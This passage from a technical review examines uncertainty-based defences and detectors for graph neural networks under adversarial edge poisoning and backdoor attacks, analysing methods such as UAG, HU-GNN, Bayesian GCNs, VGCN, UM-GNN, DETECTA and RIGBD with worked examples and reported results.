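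Han and colleagues justify their rule with a proof for a simplified one-layer model. They show that a node's entropy after averaging is at least a weighted average of its neighbours' entropies, so uncertain neighbours push the node's uncertainty up. The bound does not depend on whether predictions are correct, so a neighbour that is certain of the wrong class also lowers it.

### Diversity counts from a clean graph

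UAG's data-uncertainty branch learns from labels in the clean graph. This is reasonable for an evasion attack, because the defender trains before the attacker changes the graph, and the network then has to recognise high diversity in the altered version. In a poisoning attack, the defender may never have had a clean graph. Mettack is a poisoning attack, so UAG's results against it depend on access to a clean graph, which many real victims would lack.

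In the transductive setting, a defender who did have a clean copy of the graph could use a simpler method than UAG, either training and predicting on the clean copy or examining the edges that differ between the two versions. UAG's approach makes more sense if the graph keeps growing and most new edges are genuine.

The defender could instead count labels in the poisoned graph. This might partly work, because a node with false edges to labelled nodes of other classes would get a high count, and the network would learn to treat it as uncertain. However, the network would also learn what normal neighbourhoods look like from corrupted examples. Pairing a poisoned graph with clean counts as the training target is best avoided, because it would teach the network that attacked neighbourhoods have low diversity. In their comparison, Feng and colleagues don't test whether UAG keeps its advantage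 with counts from the poisoned graph.

### Uncertainty, or just smaller weights?

Feng and colleagues also ran a test that did not use uncertainty. They fixed the edge weight in advance and attacked the network at different values. The higher the weight, the more accuracy the network lost, because more of the attack's effect passed between nodes. They present this as evidence that edge weights matter. The result could also mean that UAG succeeds because it lowers weights in general, and that it matters little which ones.

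The five-node example shows how this could work. Give the target's message to itself a weight of 1 and every neighbour, true or false, the same weight $w$. The sum of the scores is then

$$2 + w\,(6 - 10) = 2 - 4w,$$

which is positive for any $w$ below 0.5. A fixed weight of 0.3 corrects the prediction without any information about which neighbour is false. The target simply relies more on its own features, which the attacker hasn't touched. On Citeseer under Mettack, a classifier that ignored the links even beat a GCN, so a network that pays less attention to links would be expected to do well there. The price is lower accuracy on clean graphs, where the links are informative.

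(This explanation requires that the fixed weight leave the node's message to itself alone. If it shrinks that message too, all the scores shrink together. In a trained network without constant terms, this can't change the predicted class, so any benefit would have to come from the effect of small weights on training.)

In a plot by Feng and colleagues, UAG's edge weights move towards zero as the number of random false edges increases. A comparison between UAG and an ordinary GCN therefore mixes two changes, because UAG gives less weight to edges overall and especially little to uncertain nodes. The tests of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same problem, since a larger $\alpha$ lowers every weight, not only those of uncertain nodes.

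Separating them would require a control with the same average weight. The simplest control is a GCN with one fixed edge weight, equal to UAG's average on the same attacked graph. A stricter control would keep UAG's uncertainty values but shuffle them among nodes with similar numbers of links. The spread of the weights would stay about the same, and only their assignment to nodes would become random. If UAG beat the shuffled version, the improvement could be attributed to its uncertainty estimates.

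Han and colleagues ran an experiment close to such a control, but without an attack. They used an existing method to build a graph each for Cora and Citeseer, then removed a share of each node's neighbours, either those with the highest entropy or the same number at random. Removing the uncertain neighbours improved a GCN's accuracy considerably. This is evidence that uncertain neighbours are less useful than average on a graph without deliberate tampering. In UnGSL, however, giving them a small positive weight worked better than cutting them off, so they aren't useless.

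Han and colleagues tested UnGSL on Cora with random false edges added, up to 80%. At the highest level, UnGSL raised the accuracy of one structure-learning method from 73.1% to 75.3%, compared with a rise from 84.5% to 84.9% without added edges. The benefit grew with the noise but stayed modest. The test also didn't cover edges chosen by an adversary, which may well lead to neighbours with low entropy.

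### A recent successor

In *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the weights of a node's neighbours always sum to one, which rules out a general reduction. The model, HU-GNN, weights the message from $u$ to $v$ by

$$m_{vu} = \frac{e^{r_{vu}}\,e^{-U_u}}{\sum_{k} e^{r_{vk}}\,e^{-U_k}},$$

where $r_{vu}$ is a learned score for how relevant $u$ is to $v$. If all neighbours become equally more uncertain, the factor cancels. As in UnGSL, only the sender's uncertainty counts. HU-GNN also sorts the nodes into communities and combines information from the node, its community and the whole graph, each weighted by its own uncertainty.

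HU-GNN bases a node's uncertainty on the average squared distance between its transformed features and those of its neighbours. Unlike RGCN's variance, this uncertainty rises when a node's neighbours differ from it. But an attack can raise it more for the target than for the false neighbour. If a target has three neighbours identical to itself and an attack adds a false one at distance $D$, the target's average becomes $D^2/4$. If the false neighbour has ten neighbours of its own, all identical to it, its average becomes only $D^2/11$, so it appears more reliable than the target. The penalty for uncertainty is also mild, because HU-GNN keeps uncertainty between 0 and 1. The most uncertain neighbour still has at least $e^{-1} \approx 37\%$ of the weight of an equally relevant neighbour with no uncertainty.

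Choi and colleagues report these accuracies on Cora, where GNNGuard is a 2020 defence that judges edges by the similarity of their two ends:

| Model | Clean graph | 20% of edges rewired at random | Mettack, 5% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5% | 69.5% | 55.3% |
| GNNGuard | 83.9% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| UnGSL | 83.6% | 79.5% | 78.0% |
| HU-GNN | 84.9% | 81.9% | 80.6% |

HU-GNN loses only 4.3 percentage points of accuracy under Mettack, and both models that use uncertainty beat GNNGuard. However, the GCN's loss of 26 points seems surprisingly large. When Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the edges with Mettack, a GCN on Cora-ML lost about 8 points. The graphs differ and Choi and colleagues train on fewer labels, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap makes direct comparisons between the two studies unreliable.

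The experiments also don't isolate the contribution of uncertainty. Choi and colleagues removed the community level from HU-GNN, which lowered accuracy on clean Cora by 2.5 points, and then the global level, which lowered it by 1.8. They didn't test a version with both levels intact and every uncertainty set to the same value. The comparison under attack leaves out RGCN and UAG, which fits Wang and colleagues' complaint that researchers rarely compare uncertainty-aware GNNs with one another.

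## Can averaging over graphs, or learning only from confident predictions, limit the damage?

RGCN and UAG keep the observed edges and change how much weight each message gets. Two other defenses leave message passing unchanged. The first treats the observed graph as a noisy sample and averages predictions over many plausible graphs. The second uses the GNN only to teach another network that doesn't use the edges, and gives less weight to the GNN's uncertain predictions. Both have raised accuracy on poisoned graphs. But the averaging relies on a graph model that the defender fits to the poisoned data, and the second network still learns from the GNN's confident errors at full weight.

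### How averaging could help

Averaging over graphs leaves a false edge out of some predictions, whereas averaging only over network weights keeps it in all of them. Edge dropout also leaves the edge out of some predictions, but it drops every edge with the same probability, while a graph model can give each edge its own.

Suppose a paper has three true neighbours and two false ones, both from the same wrong class, and each neighbour casts one vote for its class.

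| Probability of each true edge | Probability of each false edge | Expected votes, true class against wrong class | Share of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 1 | 3 against 2 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.7 against 0.4 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 against 1.8 | 60% |

In the last row, the defender has fitted the graph model to poisoned data and it assigns false edges the same probability as true ones, so averaging doesn't help. The true class still leads in this example, but only because all votes count equally. If each false neighbour had twice the influence of a true one, the expected votes would be 2.7 for the true class against 0.8 in the middle row, and 2.7 against 3.6 in the last.

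### Sampling graphs from a block model

Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification*, developed an early version of this idea. (They are a different group from the one behind MiBTack.) They write the probability of the unknown labels $Z$, given the known labels $Y$, the features $X$ and the observed graph $G_{\text{obs}}$, as

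$$p(Z \mid Y, X, G_{\text{obs}}) = \int p(Z \mid W, G, X)\; p(W \mid Y, X, G)\; p(G \mid \lambda)\; p(\lambda \mid G_{\text{obs}})\; dW\, dG\, d\lambda.$$

The integral is easiest to read from right to left. The observed graph makes some parameters $\lambda$ of a random-graph model more plausible than others. Each $\lambda$ generates possible graphs $G$. On each graph, the labelled papers make some network weights $W$ plausible, and each combination of weights and graph gives a prediction. The result is the average of all these predictions.

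The random-graph model is a *mixed-membership stochastic block model*. Each node $a$ has a probability $\pi_{ak}$ of acting as a member of community $k$. For every pair of nodes, the model draws a community for each of the two. If both draws give community $k$, it links the nodes with probability $\beta_k$, and otherwise with a small probability $\delta$. The overall probability of a link is therefore

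$$P(a \text{ and } b \text{ are linked}) = \delta + \sum_k \pi_{ak}\,\pi_{bk}\,(\beta_k - \delta).$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it:

1. They train an ordinary GCN on the observed graph.
2. They use its class probabilities as starting values for the memberships $\pi$ and fit the block model to the observed graph. They keep only the best estimate of the parameters, because sampled parameters can produce graphs very unlike the observed one.
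3. They draw a new graph from the block model, train a GCN on it, and collect several predictions with Monte Carlo dropout.
4. They repeat the fitting and drawing several times and average all the predictions.

The sampled graphs differ from the observed one more than the voting example suggests. In Cora, papers average about four links and classes average about 390 members, so $\beta_k$ can only be about 1%. A sampled graph therefore drops almost every observed citation, true or false, and links each paper to other likely members of its community. A false edge does damage by shifting the target's estimated community membership.

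This makes the starting values important, because they come from a GCN trained on the poisoned graph. If that GCN gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9, the target starts with a membership of (0.1, 0.9). With communities of equal size and strength, a graph drawn from these values would give the target about nine neighbours from the wrong class for each one from the right class, far worse than the two in five in the example. The fitting in step 2 may move the membership back towards the right class, but it also uses the false edges.

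### The block model under random edge changes

Zhang and colleagues attacked 40 correctly classified test nodes, one at a time, before training. For a target with $d$ links, they removed $(d+2)/2$ of its neighbours and added the same number of random neighbours from other classes. For example, a paper with four links, all to papers in its own class, would keep one of them and gain three links to papers in other classes. They generated five attacked graphs per target.

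| | Cora, no attack | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, no attack | Citeseer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GCN | 85.6% | 55.5% | 88.5% | 43.0% |
| Accuracy of Bayesian GCN | 86.5% | 69.5% | 87.0% | 66.5% |
| Average margin of GCN | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average margin of Bayesian GCN | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The gains of 14 and 23.5 percentage points are large, but the attack was mild for the number of false neighbours it added. Random false neighbours on Cora come from six different classes, so they often push the target's prediction in different directions, while an attack like Nettack pushes it towards one wrong class. Up to half of the 40 targets also differed between the two models, so the comparison is not exact.

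The method depends on how well the block model describes the graph. On clean graphs with the standard 20 labels per class, it was more accurate than a GCN on Citeseer (72.2% against 70.8%) but less accurate on Pubmed (76.6% against 78.9%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on Pubmed to its sparse communities and very uneven number of links per node, which the block model represents poorly.

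### Letting the labels judge the edges

Elinas, Bonilla and Tiao (2019), in *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data*, object that this method's distribution over graphs ignores the features and labels, and that the method therefore amounts to an ensemble of GCNs. The formula has no term for features or labels, although they do affect the starting values. Elinas, Bonilla and Tiao propose the variational GCN (VGCN), which learns a separate probability for every possible edge, partly from how well the resulting graphs predict the known labels.

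VGCN starts from a *prior*, the probability that each edge exists before the labels are taken into account. This is $\rho_1$ for an observed edge and $\rho_0$ for an unobserved one. Elinas and colleagues set $\rho_0$ to 0.00001 and chose $\rho_1$ from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 by cross-validation. Under attack, they build the prior from the perturbed graph, so its true and false edges start with the same probability, as in the last row of the voting table, and only the labels and features can distinguish them.

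Training adjusts the edge probabilities $q$ and the GCN's weights together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{A \sim q}\bigl[\log p(Y \mid X, A)\bigr] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term rewards graphs $A$ on which the GCN predicts the known labels well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily this distance is penalized. At each step the model draws three graphs, in which every edge has a strength between 0 and 1 so that gradients can reach the edge probabilities. The model averages its final prediction over 16 sampled graphs.

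The weight $\kappa$ on the KL divergence can determine whether VGCN can reject a false edge. Lowering one edge's probability from a prior of 0.99 to 0.2 adds about 3.2 to the KL divergence. With $\kappa = 1$, this improves the objective only if it improves the fit by more than raising the true-class probability of one labelled paper from 0.04 to 1 would. With $\kappa = 0.01$, an improvement equivalent to raising that probability from 0.97 to 1 is enough. Cross-validation selected a $\kappa$ below 1 in 68% of the experiments.

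Even when the penalty is low, the labels give information only about edges within about two steps of a labelled paper, because a two-layer GCN reaches no further. A false edge elsewhere has little effect on the first term. Elinas and colleagues trained on about 390 labelled papers in Cora, because they added half of the validation set to the usual 140. With only 140, more of the false edges would go undetected.

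### VGCN under attack

Elinas and colleagues used a poisoning attack that damages the graph's structure without using labels or aiming at a particular classifier. They removed 500 to 2,000 edges or added 500 to 5,000, and tested each setting on ten attacked graphs. Adding 5,000 edges roughly doubles the number of edges in Cora and Citeseer.

In the plotted results, all methods stayed accurate when edges were missing, and all became less accurate when the attack added false ones. VGCN lost the least accuracy on both citation graphs. Its advantage was clearest at 5,000 added edges, where it beat both RGCN and the block-model method. On Polblogs, which has no node features, the Bayesian methods were again the most robust, but VGCN no longer stood out.

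Elinas and colleagues also examined the graphs that VGCN learned. In their examples from Citeseer, VGCN lowered the probability of most added edges, and few ended above one half. This is encouraging, but the threshold may be too easy to meet. In a run they describe as representative, the prior for observed edges was 0.25, so an edge the model never adjusted would also stay below one half. A better test is whether false edges end with lower probabilities than true ones, which the examples don't measure over the whole graph.

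VGCN needs a probability for every pair of nodes, and Pubmed has too many pairs for this, so Elinas and colleagues split its graph into 20 parts and dropped all edges between them. VGCN was more accurate than a GCN, a GAT and RGCN when the attack added edges. But the split alone may have removed many of the added edges, a benefit the other methods didn't have.

Averaging over graphs also measures how much the predictions vary from one graph to the next, an uncertainty estimate that averaging over weights can't provide. Neither study reports whether this variation was higher for the nodes whose predictions the attack flipped.

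### UM-GNN: a teacher with edges and a student without

*Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2020; published at AAAI 2021) introduced UM-GNN, which trains two networks together. The teacher $M$ is a two-layer GCN that takes features and edges as input. The student $F$ is an ordinary three-layer network that uses only a node's own features. After training, the defender discards the teacher and uses the student's predictions.

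Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + 0.3\,L_m + 0.001\,L_s, \qquad L_m = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(M(x_i, A)\,\|\,F(x_i)\bigr).$$

$L_{\text{ce}}$ is the teacher's usual classification loss on the labelled nodes. $L_m$ pulls the student's class probabilities towards the teacher's on all nodes. $L_s$ pulls the student slightly towards equal probabilities for all classes, in case the teacher is overconfident. No term compares the student with the true labels, so the student learns about them only through the teacher.

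In each training round, UM-GNN runs the teacher several times with dropout and averages the class scores. It converts the average into probabilities, uses their entropy as the uncertainty $U_i$, computes the weights $w_i$, and updates both networks. Shanthamallu and colleagues call $U_i$ epistemic, but the entropy of an averaged prediction also includes data uncertainty.

They intend uncertain nodes to have less influence on the student. The published formula does the opposite. It sets

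$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \log\frac{1}{1+U_i},$$

and since $e^{-\alpha_i} = 1 + U_i$, the weight *rises* with uncertainty. Both the preprint and the AAAI version contain this formula. It may be a sign error in the text that the code doesn't share. Without the minus signs, the weight would be proportional to $1/(1+U_i)$, as the description implies. The table gives both versions relative to a node with zero entropy.

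| Teacher's entropy | Weight as published | Weight as described |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.95 (the maximum for seven classes) | 2.95 | 0.34 |

Even the version that matches the description only mildly reduces the weight of uncertain nodes. On Cora, a node for which the teacher's prediction is maximally uncertain still gets a third of the weight of a node for which it is certain.

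### Results by attack and budget

Shanthamallu and colleagues compared UM-GNN with a GCN, a GAT and RGCN under four global poisoning attacks, with 20 trials at each budget. They plot the accuracies and give the gains only as rough ranges:

| Attack | Changes, as a share of the original edges | Gain in accuracy over the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Random false edges | 10–100% | 5–10% |
| DICE | 10–100% | up to about 15% (Citeseer, largest budget) |
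| Mettack | 1–10% | 3–5% |
| PGD | 1–10% | 1–2% |

The gain is smallest under PGD, the attack they consider the most severe. They tested Mettack and PGD only on Cora and Citeseer, because the available code couldn't handle Pubmed. Under the random-edge attack, UM-GNN had a clear lead, while RGCN was only marginally better than a plain GCN.

UM-GNN misclassified far fewer nodes than the other models when an attack targeted single nodes. The fast gradient attack (FGA) uses a GNN's gradients to choose which edges to add to a target. Shanthamallu and colleagues chose 100 nodes that a GCN classified correctly and allowed as many changes per target as the target had edges. After poisoning on Cora, the GCN misclassified 78% of the targets, the GAT 71%, RGCN 73% and UM-GNN 21%. On Citeseer the rates were 73%, 74%, 76% and 23%.

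### When the teacher is confidently wrong

If poisoning leaves the teacher confidently wrong about a node, the prediction has low entropy, so the weighting, as described, gives the error full influence. The smoothing term offers little protection because its coefficient is 300 times smaller, assuming the term is an average over nodes, like $L_m$.

Whether the student repeats the error depends on the other nodes. Take a group of papers with practically identical features. The student has to give them all the same prediction, and the one that minimises $L_m$ is the weighted average of the teacher's predictions,

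$$F = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,M_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The table applies this to a group of 20 papers from one class, with two possible classes. When the teacher is right, it gives the true class a probability of 0.9.

| Teacher's errors in the group | Student's probability for the true class, equal weights | The same, weights as described |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error, true class at 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 12 errors, true class at 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
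| 12 errors, true class at 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

When the teacher makes a single confident error, the student still predicts correctly because the teacher's predictions for 19 similar papers outweigh it. The uncertainty weights make the result slightly worse, since the teacher's error has lower uncertainty than its correct predictions. With 12 less confident errors, the weights raise the true class to just over one half, but with 12 confident errors they again make the result worse.

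This could explain why UM-GNN did well under FGA but gained little under PGD. FGA corrupts the neighbourhood of one target, while the student learns from thousands of other papers. A global attack such as PGD corrupts the teacher's predictions for many papers at once, and if the errors fall on papers with similar vocabularies, the student learns them as if they were a real pattern. Under FGA, the student would have resisted the attack even without a measure of uncertainty.

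### Immune to what?

Shanthamallu and colleagues describe UM-GNN as immune to evasion attacks by design. This is true for edge changes at prediction time, whatever the attacker's budget, because the student's prediction depends only on $x_i$. This immunity doesn't depend on uncertainty, since the student would be just as immune with equal or random weights. The student also gives no sign that an attack has taken place.

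The protection ends if the defender retrains on the changed graph, because the evasion attack then becomes a poisoning attack. The protection also requires useful node features. For graphs without them, Shanthamallu and colleagues suggest using a GNN as the student, which would remove the protection.

It also does not cover attacks that change the features, as Nettack can. The student may be more vulnerable to these than a GNN, because it relies on the features alone, while a GNN can partly compensate for altered features by using the true neighbours. Later work on similar students treats this as a known weakness. *NOSMOG* (2022) adds adversarially altered features during training to counter it. *Diffusion-Assisted Distillation for Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning with MLPs* (2025) tested a standard gradient attack on the features and found that its own student withstood the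 attack while earlier ones did not.

### What a feature-only network achieves

Any network that ignores edges has the same immunity, so UM-GNN has to beat one that learns directly from the labels. The accuracy of this control varies a lot between studies:

| Study | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Shanthamallu and colleagues | 55.1% | 46.5% |
| Elinas and colleagues, quoting earlier work | 59.1% | 58.4% |
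| *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* | 64.6% | 67.7% |

Shanthamallu and colleagues added results for feature-only networks in the AAAI version and dismiss them as trivial. But a strong attack can make a GNN less accurate than even this weak control. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that Mettack, with a budget of 20% of the edges, cut a GCN's accuracy to 32.0% on Cora and 49.4% on Citeseer, far below the feature-only network. Under Nettack on Citeseer, the feature-only network classified 70.6% of the targets correctly and beat every GNN in the comparison, including those with defences. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that when attacks are tailored to each model, even the best existing defences become less accurate than a feature-only network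 as the attack budget grows.

The edges are still worth using when the attacker changes fewer of them. When Jin and colleagues ran Mettack on Cora, a GCN's accuracy was 65.6% with 10% of the edges changed and 54.9% with 15%. A feature-only network would therefore overtake the GCN at around those budgets, allowing for differences in set-up. UM-GNN's tests with Mettack stop at 10%, where it beats the GCN and so probably beats the feature-only network too. That lead would make sense, because UM-GNN's student learns from the teacher's predictions for all 2,708 papers in Cora, while the feature-only network has only 140 labels.

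Beating this control shows that the teacher helps, but testing whether the *uncertainty weights* help would require a comparison with a student trained in the same way with equal weights. *Edge-free but Structure-aware* (2023) describes GLNN, a 2022 method that trains such a student, an edge-free network, on a GNN's outputs by ordinary distillation. Shanthamallu and colleagues don't report a comparison of this kind, so UM-GNN's gains may come from distillation alone.

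More recent designs keep a GNN at prediction time and combine it with a feature-only network. *Less is More* (2025) found that its combination was less accurate than competing models on clean Cora but more accurate as Mettack's budget grew. *β-GNN* (2025) learns how much weight to give each network. With five false edges per target on Pubmed, the combination raised a GAT's accuracy from 71.7% to 84.3%. The learned weight didn't clearly shift away from the GAT, although one would expect it to under attack.

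## Can uncertainty reveal which nodes or edges were attacked?

The defences discussed so far try to keep predictions correct despite an attack. A detector instead flags nodes or edges that an attacker may have changed, without changing the network, so that a person can inspect or remove them. Researchers have tried two uncertainty signals for this, disagreement among a node's neighbours and instability in the node's prediction when edges are removed. In many tests, both rank attacked nodes well above typical clean ones, but attacked nodes can be so rare that most flagged nodes would still be clean.

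### Likely errors and tampering

A paper that covers two subjects tends to have an uncertain prediction and neighbours from different classes, even if nobody has altered its citations. The cause of the uncertainty doesn't matter when deciding whether to abstain, but a detector has to distinguish such papers from attacked ones. A GCN with 81.5% accuracy, as on clean Cora, would misclassify 1,850 of 10,000 nodes before any attack. If an attack caused 100 more errors, a detector that flagged every misclassified node and nothing else would raise 1,950 alarms, about 5% of them due to the attack.

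Real detectors make mistakes as well. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 nodes are under attack, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 7.5% of its 1,070 alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of nodes is under attack, the detector catches a share $r$ of those (its *recall*) and it flags a share $f$ of the clean nodes, the share of correct alarms (its *precision*) is

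$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, $f$ would have to fall from 10% to 0.8%.

Most detection studies report only the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare attacked nodes are. If the scores of clean and attacked nodes follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of about 0.93, as good as nearly all the published results below. Adding a second detector with the same error rates would help if the two made independent mistakes. Of the 163 nodes flagged by both, 64 (39%) would then be attacked. But both detectors are likely to flag a clean paper that spans two subjects.

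A larger share of alarms is correct under a global attack, because it touches more nodes. Changing 5% of the edges in the largest connected component of Cora takes 251 changes, which touch up to 502 of its 2,485 nodes. If all 502 were touched, two thirds of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

### Disagreement among neighbours

When an attacker adds false edges to a node, some of its neighbours usually support its original class while others support the class the attacker wants. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, use this conflict to find attacked nodes. They also describe two earlier methods for finding such nodes. Prox measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions in a node's neighbourhood, and DTA applies a statistical test to the Jensen–Shannon divergence of those predictions. The Jensen–Shannon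 divergence of a group of predictions is calculated in the same way as the mutual information of an ensemble, with neighbours in place of ensemble members.

Disagreement between neighbours' predictions can reveal an attack that is not visible in the network's confidence. In the earlier example with two false edges, the network predicts the wrong class with confidence 0.88, the same confidence it had in the right class before the attack. But when each neighbour's prediction is computed from its own scores, the probability of the true class is 0.88 for each of the three true neighbours and almost zero for the two false ones. The variance of the neighbours' predictions, along the direction in which they differ most, rises from zero before the attack to 0.37 after it.

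Xu and colleagues' detector, DETECTA, works as follows:

1. It trains a simplified two-layer GCN, without the non-linear function, on the attacked graph.
2. For each neighbour of a node, it takes ten random walks of three steps, which favour the nodes that contribute most to the neighbour's predicted class. It adds up the class probabilities of the nodes along each walk, giving less weight to later steps, and averages over the walks. These probabilities come from each node's own features, because a GNN's averaging makes nearby predictions similar and hides the conflict.
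3. It computes the covariance matrix of the neighbours' results. The largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the direction of greatest disagreement, is the node's score.

The score can fall as an attack adds more false neighbours, and it can be high for a node that was not attacked. If a node has three true neighbours and every neighbour's class is predicted with certainty, adding one false neighbour gives a variance of 0.38 and adding three gives the maximum of 0.50, but adding 16 gives only 0.27. A genuine paper with three neighbours in each of two subjects also scores 0.50.

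A second version of DETECTA replaces the covariance matrix with a matrix of similarities between neighbours and again takes the largest eigenvalue as the score. Under the published formula and settings, every entry of this matrix lies between 0.84 and 1. The score for a node with $n$ neighbours therefore lies between $0.84n + 0.16$ and $n$, so it is close to a count of neighbours, and disagreement between them slightly *lowers* it. This version may find targets partly because an attack can double their number of links, although the code may differ from the formula.

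Xu and colleagues tested the detectors on Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the four graphs, using the covariance version of DETECTA. Amen, GAE and Jaccard don't use a classifier's predictions. Amen checks whether links and features are consistent, GAE reconstructs the graph and checks for large errors, and Jaccard measures how many words linked papers share. IG-JSMA is another gradient-based attack on single nodes.

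| Attack | Amen | GAE | Jaccard | Prox | DTA | DETECTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| FGA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| DICE | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Mettack | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Disagreement between predictions is usually a better signal than the alternatives, but Amen does as well as DETECTA under IG-JSMA, and GAE beats Prox under both global attacks. For DICE and Mettack, a "victim" is any node whose neighbourhood the attack changed, whether or not its prediction flipped, so these rows measure how well each method detects tampering, not errors.

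The targeted attacks had 40 target nodes per graph. Even if an attacker hit all 40 in Cora at once, they would make up only 1.6% of the nodes, and about 12% of the alarms from a detector with the error rates in the earlier example would be correct. DETECTA does much worse when Nettack alters other nodes and leaves the target's own links unchanged. The AUROC of the covariance version is then 0.59 on Cora and 0.58 on Pubmed, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

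### Predictions that shift when edges vanish

Edge dropping compares the predictions for one node across several versions of the graph, whereas disagreement compares different nodes on a single graph. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use edge dropping in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* to defend against *backdoor* attacks, a form of poisoning. The attacker links a small pattern of extra nodes, the *trigger*, to some training nodes and relabels those training nodes as a chosen class. The network learns to associate the trigger with that class, so it later assigns the class to any node with a trigger but classifies other nodes normally.

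If the prediction for a poisoned node depends on the trigger, it should change a lot when the connecting edge disappears. The defence, RIGBD, looks for such changes among the labelled nodes:

1. It trains a network on the poisoned graph. Each layer averages only over a node's neighbours and leaves out the node itself.
2. It removes every edge with probability 0.5 and predicts all nodes again. In the main experiments, it does this 20 times.
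3. It adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between a node's original prediction and the 20 new ones. This sum is the node's instability score.
4. It sorts the labelled nodes by instability and takes the label of the most unstable one as the attacker's class. It then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flags every node above them.

For example, let T be the attacker's class. If the sorted labels are T, T, T, A, T, T, A, B, the defence flags the first six nodes, including one clean node from class A. It then trains a new network to give class T a low probability on the flagged nodes.

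Leaving out the node itself matters because dropping edges would otherwise also change how much a clean node contributes to its own average. With equal weights, a paper with four neighbours would make up a fifth of its own average, and a third after two of those neighbours are dropped.

Random dropping also works on triggers that have several edges. When a trigger has two edges to its target, removing one at a time often changes nothing, but a random pass removes both with probability 1/4. Over 20 passes, the chance of removing both in at least one pass is 99.7%. With five edges, the chance of removing all of them in at least one pass is only 47%.

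### What the theorems cover

Zhang and colleagues support the method with theorems about clean nodes. They assume that a node's features depend on its class, that the features are independent of each other and that none exceeds a bound $B$. In expectation, dropping edges then leaves the output of one layer unchanged before the non-linear function. They also bound how far the output $h^k$ of a single pass strays from this expectation:

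$$P\left(\lVert h^k - \mathbb{E}[h]\rVert \ge t\right) \le 2M\exp\left(-\frac{d_k\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $d_k$ is the number of remaining neighbours, and $\rho$ is the largest singular value of the layer's weights. The proof also assumes that all nodes have the same number of neighbours.

The bound is mostly uninformative for citation graphs. Cora has 1,433 binary features, so the distance can't exceed $\rho\sqrt{1433}$. Even at that distance, the right-hand side is $2866\,e^{-d_k/2}$, which is below 1 only if at least 16 neighbours are left. The average paper in Cora has about four neighbours before any dropping.

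For poisoned nodes, the theory shows only that the defence drops a single trigger edge in half of the passes on average. No theorem guarantees that predictions for poisoned nodes shift more than those for clean nodes, so the evidence for this claim is experimental.

### How well edge dropping finds backdoors

In those experiments, with ten passes on Cora, the average instability was 12.7 for poisoned nodes and between 0.5 and 0.7 for clean nodes with one to three links. On Texas, a small graph whose linked nodes mostly differ in class, the average was 4.1 for poisoned nodes and up to 1.5 for the clean groups. These averages don't show how often clean nodes are as unstable as poisoned ones.

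The table shows recall followed by precision, in percent, for three attacks. GTA generates a separate trigger for each node, UGBA makes triggers resemble their targets, and DPGBA makes triggers resemble ordinary nodes in the graph. OGB-arxiv is a citation graph of 169,343 papers.

| Graph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.2 / 94.0 | 96.8 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Citeseer | 94.7 / 100 | 93.4 / 98.6 | 97.4 / 100 |
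| Pubmed | 82.0 / 90.5 | 88.7 / 96.6 | 85.0 / 91.0 |
| Flickr | 69.5 / 98.1 | 98.6 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 100 |
| OGB-arxiv | 84.9 / 90.3 | 95.6 / 96.3 | 90.5 / 93.9 |

A defender needs to know the precision at a threshold usable in practice, and RIGBD's is high, though it was 70% on Texas. The setting helps because RIGBD searches only the labelled nodes, where poisoned nodes are more common than in the whole graph, and because the attacker has given them all the same label. Nettack's victims are usually unlabelled and come from many classes, so RIGBD's stopping rule couldn't find them.

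On a clean graph, the rule still flags at least one node, because it always treats the most unstable node as poisoned. A defender therefore can't use it to determine whether an attack has happened. Such false alarms reduced accuracy only slightly. A network trained this way on clean Cora had an accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 84.4% for a GCN.

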